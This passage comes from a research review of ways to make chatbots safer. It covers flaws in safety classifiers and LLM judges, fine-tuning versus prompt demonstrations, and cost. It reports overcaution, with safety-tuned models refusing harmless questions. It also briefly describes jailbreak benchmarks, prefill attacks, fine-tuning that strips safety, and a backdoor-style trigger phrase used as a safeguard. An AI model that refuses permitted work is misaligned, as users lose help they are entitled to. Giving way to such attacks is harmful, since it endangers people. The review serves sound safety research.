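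SRD's models all date from 2024, and they continued written text instead of answering users. As with SafeRI's detector, many of their flags would be false in ordinary use. In the detection test, the best of the four models wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless texts and missed no toxic ones, while the smallest wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 9.5%. If 3% of replies were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the best model's flags would be false, and more than 60% of the smallest model's.

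## How reliable the safety scores are

Most safety results for repair and steering are percentages from a classifier or a language model acting as a judge. People usually check only a small sample of the scores. The scorer's mistakes can make a real improvement look small or favour one method over another.

### What an 81% accurate classifier can measure

Liang and colleagues scored TEMP and ISAAC with a RoBERTa classifier that labels 80.88% of replies correctly. They estimate its error in the overall share of unsafe replies at 1.7%. This error is smaller than the classifier's error on individual replies because wrongly flagged replies offset missed ones.

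The DiaSafety test set has 501 unsafe replies and 594 safe ones. The estimate assumes that the classifier flags 80% of the unsafe replies (its *sensitivity*) and passes 80% of the safe ones (its *specificity*). Liang and colleagues call these precision and the false positive rate, but their calculation uses them as sensitivity and specificity. At these rates, the classifier would flag 0.8 × 501 + 0.2 × 594 = 519.6 replies. This is 18.6 more than the actual number of unsafe replies, a difference of 1.7% of all 1,095 replies. But the classifier would miss about 100 unsafe replies and wrongly flag about 119 safe ones, so one label in five would be wrong.

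The mistakes nearly cancel because the test set is almost evenly split between safe and unsafe replies. Successful repair makes unsafe replies rarer, and false alarms then outnumber misses. The table shows the same classifier's expected results at different true rates. The last column shows the results if people then reviewed every flagged reply without mistakes.

| Truly unsafe | Flagged by the classifier | Counted as unsafe after people review the flags |
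|---|---|---|
| 45.8% (DiaSafety test set) | 47.5% | 36.6% |
| 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 10% | 26% | 8% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% |

If a method cuts the true share of unsafe replies from 20% to 10%, the share the classifier labels unsafe falls from 32% to 26%. The classifier would label 20% of replies unsafe even if all of them were safe.

The 1.7% also depends on the assumption that sensitivity and specificity are equal. A classifier with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% would still label about 81% of this test set correctly, but it would flag only 410 replies, which would put the overall share off by 8.3 percentage points.

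The five annotators reviewed only flagged replies, so they could remove false alarms but not find unsafe replies the classifier had missed. On the original test set, their review would increase the error in the measured unsafe rate, from 1.7 points too high to about 9 points too low. The review does help with comparisons, because a fall in the true rate from 20% to 10% would appear as a fall from 16% to 8%, which is also a halving. But this works only if the classifier misses the same proportion of unsafe replies from each system.

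### When rewriting changes the error rate

A classifier may well miss a larger share of unsafe replies after rewriting, because a rewriter can remove the rude wording and leave the harmful content. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of unsafe original replies but only 40% of unsafe rewrites, and wrongly flags 20% of safe replies in both cases. If rewriting raised the true unsafe share from 20% to 30%, the flagged share would still fall from 32% to 26%. The flagged share would fall by the same amount if rewriting cut the true unsafe share to 10% and the classifier still caught 80% of unsafe replies.

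Researchers can correct a classifier's percentage if they know its error rates:

true unsafe share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With both rates at 80%, this formula corrects a measured 32% to 20%. It dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge answers. The paper estimates the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set.

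Small calibration sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If people had labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe replies, a corrected estimate of 10% unsafe would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even with unlimited test replies. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about 4 points.

To save labels, a researcher might use one calibration set for several systems. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the test answers differ from the calibration answers, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer.

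Fiedler measures a judge's quality by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology exam questions, a Mistral Large judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. A comparison that used the same calibration for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

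These were exam answers, not safety judgements. But a rewriter can change a reply's style as much as switching models would, so a classifier's error rates on original replies may not apply to the rewrites.

### The limits of Perspective API

Perspective API, which Welleck and colleagues used to score their corrector, has further problems as a measure of repair. It scores a reply without considering the message before it, so it may mark "Calling her a stupid cow is cruel" as toxic for repeating the insult. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the service labels replies opposing hate speech as hateful. This puts methods that teach a chatbot to object at a disadvantage to methods that teach it to change the subject.

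The service defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A polite recommendation of a dangerous drug dose doesn't fit this definition. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so it can miss harm later in a long answer. Its errors also vary by language and dialect. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Other studies found that it flags African-American English too often.

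#### Scores that change over time

Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective, has sometimes retrained the model without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether models produce toxic text. The published scores, from 2020 or earlier, marked 21,744 openings as toxic. In February 2023, the service marked 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% decrease, though their counts give 46%.

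They also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 24 models changed rank, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The score of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text, only months after its publication. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied an older method's result from its paper could have reported an improvement that came entirely from changes to the API. Welleck and colleagues' corrector beat Quark by 0.9 points, which is meaningful only if the same version of the API scored both.

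Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets, but these don't cover a new rewriter's output.

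The replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its developers warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model name that users call. Researchers can download the weights of the classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, keep one version, and supply a written definition of harm, but scores from studies with different definitions still aren't comparable. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

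### When the method and the judge learn from the same source

A fixed, well-documented classifier can still give inflated safety scores to a method trained on the same data. Director's narrow lead over the safety demonstrations of Meade and colleagues on the BAD classifier may be an example, since Director and the classifier shared training data. If mild swearing is labelled unsafe in that data but polite agreement with a prejudice is labelled safe, Director will learn to avoid the swearing and allow the agreement, and the classifier will score its replies as safe.

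Director leads on the BAD classifier, but the demonstrations have a small lead on two classifiers trained on different data. This suggests that Director benefited from sharing training data with the BAD classifier. The results could also differ because the other two classifiers, unlike the BAD classifier, ignore the user's message. A more direct test would be to train Director on other data and measure whether its lead on the BAD classifier shrinks.

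Perspective also gave Director better scores, and it may not be independent either, since it grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. But a simpler explanation for these scores is that only 1.5% of Director's replies contained a word from the researchers' list of offensive terms, compared with 5.8% of those written with demonstrations.

Aligner has a similar problem, because GPT-4 wrote some of its training corrections and also judged its answers. If GPT-4 favors its own style of revision, Aligner will score higher for having learned that style, although the human check on GPT-4's comparisons provides some protection.

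### Language models as judges

A language model can read the whole conversation, which avoids Perspective's main weakness, but superficial features of a reply can still affect its judgment. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to safety-related prompts. They added an apology to the start of a copy of each reply and asked the judge whether the original or the copy was safer. The harmful content was the same in both, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy by a net 97% (wins minus losses) and GPT-4o by 83%. One judge, Command R, chose the original by 49%.

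The effect was smaller when judges compared replies from two different models, as they would in an ordinary evaluation. Adding an apology to one model's replies then shifted its win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the two replies shifted the win rate by up to 29 points.

The preference for apologies makes repair especially hard to measure, because many correctors and safety demonstrations teach a model to sound sorry or concerned. A rewrite that adds "I'm sorry to hear that" but keeps the bad advice could win the comparison. Campbell and colleagues' two judges differed by up to 15 points on the same corrections, so the choice of judge can also affect a result more than the choice of method.

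Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that making replies longer without changing their meaning had little effect, moving win rates by less than 2.5 points. This partly answers the concern that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the judge Meade and colleagues used, favoured replies generated with demonstrations because they were longer. However, Meade and colleagues also prompted the judge to consider depth and level of detail, and longer replies often have more of both. They randomised the order of the replies, so a preference for one position would not consistently help the same system.

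Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the model judges closest to human opinion were not always the hardest to mislead, although researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. For example, if most of the safe replies in a test begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by labeling apologies as safe. Combining several judges improved both agreement with people and resistance to such features, but did not remove the problem. Agreement also varies widely, and Fiedler cites tests in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%.

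All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may judge replies differently. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also altered existing replies instead of using a corrector's output, so their results are only indirect evidence about how well judges and people agree on rewritten replies.

#### Human labels

Lee and colleagues' correction treats the human label as correct, which is harder to justify when people disagree, as Meade and colleagues' American raters often did. A panel in another country might have preferred different replies, particularly when choosing between a direct objection and a gentle question.

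The share of replies labeled unsafe also depends on how votes are combined. SafeConv labeled a reply unsafe if it received at least one unsafe vote, and a majority rule would have produced a lower share from the same votes. Reporting how the votes were split would show which results depend on this choice.

### What a sound comparison would report

To compare two repair methods fairly, researchers would run both on the same conversations and have people label a random sample of each method's replies without knowing which method wrote them. The sample must include replies that the classifier passed. The labelling need not be expensive. In TEMP's best DiaSafety result, about 392 of the 501 rewrites counted as safe. At the tweet-labelling rates in *Distill or Annotate?*, three labels for each of those 392 would cost about $215.

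The labels would give each method its own sensitivity, specificity and J, and a corrected unsafe share with a confidence interval. If J clearly differs between the methods, they shouldn't share a calibration set. In Fiedler's simulations, an estimator called PPI++ was more stable than the 1978 formula. PPI++ starts with the unsafe share in a method's human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how much the classifier's flag rate in the full test differs from its rate in the sample.

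Readers also need the classifier's version, its threshold for calling a reply unsafe, the date of scoring, and any training data it shares with the methods. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text so that others can rescore it. If a language model judges the replies, researchers should show it each pair in both orders, and they can repeat the apology test to estimate how much of a method's advantage comes from tone. They should also include conversations where the original reply was already safe, so that people can count how many good replies each method made worse.

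## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Few experiments compare supervised fine-tuning with a method that needs fewer resources on the same model. On OPT-6.7B, Meade and colleagues found that ten safety demonstrations roughly matched fine-tuning on safety and kept replies more relevant. On Alpaca-7B, the Aligner corrector made answers about as harmless as fine-tuning did and kept them more helpful. Neither model had prior safety training, and each experiment tried only one fine-tuning recipe. The rest of the comparison has to combine results from different models and datasets, and fine-tuning has improved since 2023 and now needs fewer resources.

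### Safety on familiar inputs

Fine-tuning needs far fewer safety examples than SafeConv or ProsocialDialog contains. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones with safe answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the safe answers, mostly refusals, and the researchers reviewed them. They trained only a small adapter, on two GPUs.

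Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense changed by less than a point. One of the two automatic scorers was trained on the same collection of hostile questions that the safety examples came from, but the researchers' own blind comparison also favoured the safety-tuned models.

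With more examples, the model became overcautious. After training on 2,000, LLaMA 7B responded to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", as if they were dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Prompts can also cause this problem, as Goal Prioritization did.

Fine-tuning and demonstrations each clearly help a model with no safety training, but none of these studies directly compares the two on familiar inputs. The studies used different models, test messages and scorers, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

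### Reply quality

Most of the safe answers in that training data were refusals, so a model trained on it learns to refuse. OpenAI has since changed what its safety training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5, which trains the model to give as much help as the safety policy allows.

The supervised stage gets its training data by prompting a model, much as Constitutional AI used prompted revisions. A reasoning model receives each request together with the written policy and an instruction to consult it. It responds with a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. A second model removes unsafe answers. Fine-tuning then uses the remaining answers and their reasoning as targets for the same requests without the policy.

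Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars without a key. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
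| Overview with some detail that goes too far | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Overview of well-known methods and how to guard against them | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores means that helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation, and a bare refusal earns almost nothing.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completion and the other with refusal. Reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training also reduced clearly unsafe answers by a third.

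In automatic grading, the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale of 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with safety education scores 2, so adding an explanation is enough to raise the score by a point. The grading also showed slightly more violations on malicious requests about wrongdoing, which Yuan and colleagues think were mostly minor.

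GPT-5's unsafe answers were milder than those of o3, OpenAI's earlier refusal-trained model. On 620 biology-related requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much more than safety training.

The experiment has no condition with demonstrations or a corrector, so it can't show which approach gives better replies. But it does make the older OPT comparison a poor guide to what fine-tuning can achieve now.

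Researchers have since pursued the same goal without retraining. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), an earlier method, SafeSteer, shifts the model's internal activity towards safe content for each category of harm. *ALTSTEER* keeps the refusal and is meant to make it more explanatory and constructive.

#### Prompting and fine-tuning on general tasks

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) provides better direct evidence on whether examples in a prompt can replace fine-tuning in general, although it concerns following instructions, not safety. It introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt with a set of rules and three carefully written examples. With this prompt, untuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B appeared to outperform versions that had been fine-tuned and, in some cases, then trained on human feedback.

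In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on nine models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Four of the nine models appear here.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, fine-tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
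| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only for the two models in the original claim, and it lost the second turn for all nine, often by a wide margin. The examples also contribute less to the score than they seem to. With URIAL's settings for choosing each next word, an untuned Mistral model scored 6.61 without any prompt and 7.00 with the full prompt.

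Zhao and colleagues then gave both approaches the same data, from 3 examples to 4,000. With high-quality examples, their first-turn scores were almost identical. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did worse than they did with no examples. The researchers infer that the models copy the style of the examples too closely. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30.

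The weakness on second turns matters for a chatbot because users often reach an unsafe subject gradually. Part of this weakness comes from showing the model only single-turn examples. When Zhao and colleagues used two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned version. Many of Meade and colleagues' demonstrations had two exchanges, so their method may have less of this weakness, but nobody has compared it with a fine-tuned model in long conversations.

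### Safety on new kinds of input

The OPT-6.7B experiment offers some direct evidence here, because the test messages came from DiaSafety while the demonstrations and most of the fine-tuning data on unsafe remarks came from other sources. All of these datasets contain insults and prejudice, however, so the subject was the same. For kinds of harm that the examples don't cover, the evidence on the two approaches comes from separate studies.

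The effects of fine-tuning can fail to carry over to requests that are worded slightly differently. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others on the same requests phrased as commands. The models trained on questions complied with harmful commands more often than those trained on commands.

Demonstrations can also mislead a model when their replies fit the conversations poorly. Meade and colleagues saw no loss of safety when they shuffled safe replies, but they shuffled them only among ten similar conversations. Zhao and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 with the right answers in its three examples and 6.25 with no examples. Its score was 6.26 when the right answers were replaced with answers to other questions in the same category, and 3.73 when the replacements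 came from a different category. A developer who assembles demonstrations automatically could therefore make the chatbot perform worse than it would with no demonstrations.

#### Training a model to recover from its own mistakes

One reason that fine-tuning generalises poorly is that the training replies come from someone else. The model sees how a careful writer would answer, but it doesn't see what to do after it has started to go wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, address this for models that reason at length before answering. Their method works as follows:

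1. The model reasons about a training request while a guard model labels each token safe or unsafe.
2. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the software cuts off the reasoning at the first unsafe token. It stores this unsafe beginning with the request.
3. The model later continues from the stored beginning. It receives a reward of 1 if it ends with a safe answer and 0 if it doesn't. For harmless requests, a refusal also earns 0.
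4. When the store is full, the oldest entries drop out, so that it reflects the mistakes the model is making now.

This is repair moved into training. Unlike SafeRI, which needs its detector every time the chatbot runs, Self-ReSET needs the guard only during training.

The researchers used 3,000 requests, half of them harmless. The table compares the result with STAR-1, which is supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples of safe reasoning, and with reinforcement learning that uses the same reward but no stored mistakes. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak and Fortress contain disguised ones. AIME is a maths test. Higher scores are better throughout, so a high XSTest score means few needless refusals.

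| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, unchanged | 23.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 91.2 | 51.9 |
| STAR-1 | 92.4 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.1 | 70.5 | 66.4 | 95.2 | 50.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 96.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 63.3 | 56.0 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 60.0 |
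| STAR-1 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 87.6 | 46.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.0 | 82.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 60.0 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.1 | 95.1 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 62.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on the direct requests but much worse than the other methods on the disguised ones. It also made the chatbot refuse many more harmless requests. The stored mistakes account for much of the difference, since they added 12 to 21 points on WildJailbreak and about 15 on Fortress compared with plain reinforcement learning.

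Fortress is a fairer test of new inputs than WildJailbreak, which supplied some of the training requests, though only undisguised ones. On Fortress, Self-ReSET beat STAR-1 by 13 points for the first model and 4 for the second. Another attack gradually plays down the harm within the model's reasoning. Most of these attacks still worked on the first model, although Self-ReSET raised its share of safe outcomes from 0% to 23.5%.

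The method also depends on the guard. If the guard misses a dangerous drug dose, the mistake never enters the store. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the guard with a detector suited to the particular model's mistakes.

Their results fit with *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compares 32 models and attributes the safety of the top three to reasoning and self-reflection. Those models differ in many other ways, so the ranking alone is weak evidence for that explanation.

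#### Repairing the text a model first learns from

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, move repair even earlier, into pretraining. They split ordinary web text into an opening and a continuation of 128 tokens. A rewriter then replaces an unsafe continuation but leaves the unsafe opening in place. Like Xu and colleagues' baked-in training, this teaches the model to continue safely from an unsafe opening.

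The rewriter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which at first refused to rewrite unsafe text. Tan and colleagues trained it with two rewards. For a safe passage, the reward was 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. For an unsafe passage, the reward was the average of a judge's safety and quality scores. By the end of training, the rewriter's versions of safe passages shared 98% of their tokens with the originals, compared with about 63% for unsafe ones. TEMP's rephraser was not trained to copy safe passages.

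The researchers then continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on text chosen for its unsafe content. In the versions with a judge, a separate model scored several possible continuations, and the Llama model learned to prefer the best one. The safety score in the table is the average of five tests. The win rate compares each model's continuations of unsafe openings with those of the unchanged model, which scores 50 by definition.

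| Training | Safety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary training on the same text | 75.5 | 52.6 |
| Imitating the rewrites | 86.5 | 50.6 |
| Judge chooses among the original and 16 attempts by the model | 91.1 | 77.7 |
| The same, with the rewrite as another choice | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Imitating the model's own single attempts, no judge | 99.5 | 0.2 |

The best result, 91.1, came without the rewriter, and adding the rewriter's output lowered the score slightly. The rewriter was more useful for a model trained from scratch, where imitating the rewrites raised safety from 85.2 to 96.7. Adding a judge raised safety by less than another point but greatly improved the quality of the text.

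The model in the last row produced meaningless strings of words and symbols, almost all of which counted as safe.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, and their main runs used 64 graphics processors. The method is an option for companies that train their own models, but not for a developer who wants to correct an existing chatbot.

### Cost

None of these studies measures the methods' costs at the same level of traffic, so this example relies on assumptions. Suppose a chatbot reads 300 tokens of conversation and writes 100 for each reply, and that input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $4. These prices are round numbers, not any provider's rates. A million replies would then cost $700 before any safety measure is added.

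Ten demonstrations of 60 tokens add 600 tokens to every prompt, or $600 per million replies. A corrector as large as the chatbot reads the conversation and the draft, then writes a second reply, which adds $800 per million replies. If a detector priced at a tenth of the input price reads every reply and sends only 5% to the corrector, the two together add $80 per million replies. Fine-tuning adds no cost per reply but costs, say, $2,000 per round for examples, training and tests.

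*Prompt caching* changes these figures. A server can store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. We assume that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that 250 of the 300 conversation tokens are earlier turns.

| Added cost per million replies | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten demonstrations for everyone | $600 | $60 |
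| Ten demonstrations retrieved for each reply | $600 | $825 |
| Corrector on every reply | $800 | $575 |
| Detector, and corrector on 5% of replies | $80 | $80 |

Retrieved demonstrations require the most computation because they come at the start of the prompt, so when they change, the server can't reuse its work on the conversation that follows. Choosing the demonstrations once per conversation would avoid most of this extra computation in long chats. Fixed demonstrations require little computation, but in Meade and colleagues' experiments, closely matched ones led to safer replies.

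Which method is cheaper then depends on traffic. At 100,000 replies a month, fixed demonstrations cost $6 with caching or $60 without, so a $2,000 round of fine-tuning would take years to pay off. At 100 million replies a month, the demonstrations cost $6,000 or $60,000, and fine-tuning is cheaper even if the developer repeats it every month. A round of fine-tuning breaks even at about 33 million replies with caching and 3.3 million without.

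Two other expenses could change this comparison. Demonstrations can make replies longer, as they did for OPT-30B, whose replies to ProsocialDialog grew by 38%. The same growth here would add $152 per million replies, more than the cached demonstrations themselves cost. However, a provider may charge more to run a customer's fine-tuned model. A 20% surcharge would add $95 per million replies with caching, and fine-tuning would then never become cheaper than fixed demonstrations on these figures.

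The $2,000 estimate also depends on a guess about the data required. Annotation on the scale of SafeConv cost about $8,000, whereas Bianchi and colleagues needed a few hundred machine-written answers and some time to check them.

### Speed of change and removability

Meade and colleagues claim that adding demonstrations is faster than fine-tuning. This is plausible, since a developer can add an example to a prompt in minutes, but it is an inference because nobody has timed both methods on the same failure. The simplest prompt change is a safety reminder in the system prompt, which *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* traces to work from 2023.

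Fine-tuning has become quicker too. If a few hundred machine-written examples are enough, writing them and training an adapter needn't take long. Testing may well take longer than either, and a new prompt needs it as much as a new adapter does. Goal Prioritization, for example, caused side effects by changing only the prompt.

A developer can also put a separate model in front of the chatbot. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a "defender" model reads each request. It blocks clearly high-risk requests and passes the rest to the chatbot, with its safety assessment added to the prompt. The chatbot's weights stay the same, so the developer can change the defender within a day or use it with another chatbot. But the defender adds a step before every reply, and one version runs a longer analysis to catch disguised requests.

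The same separation makes these protections easy to remove. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's prompt, corrector or defender, just as they could leave out the separate filters that Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid. This is a much smaller concern for a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers and never releases the weights.

Safety that comes from training stays with the weights, but later training can weaken it. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how even a small amount of fine-tuning on a customer's data can undo it, by accident or on purpose. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* warns that further training, and training a smaller model on a larger one's output, may systematically weaken safety. It also identifies a risk in services that let users write the first words of the model's reply, which users can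 do without access to the weights.

Several defences try to preserve trained-in safety when a customer fine-tunes the model. SafeTune mixes a small number of safety examples into the customer's data, and DeepAlign limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a reply. BackdoorAlign trains the model to associate safe behaviour with a secret phrase, which the provider then adds to users' prompts. Someone who runs that model without the phrase would lose this safeguard as well.
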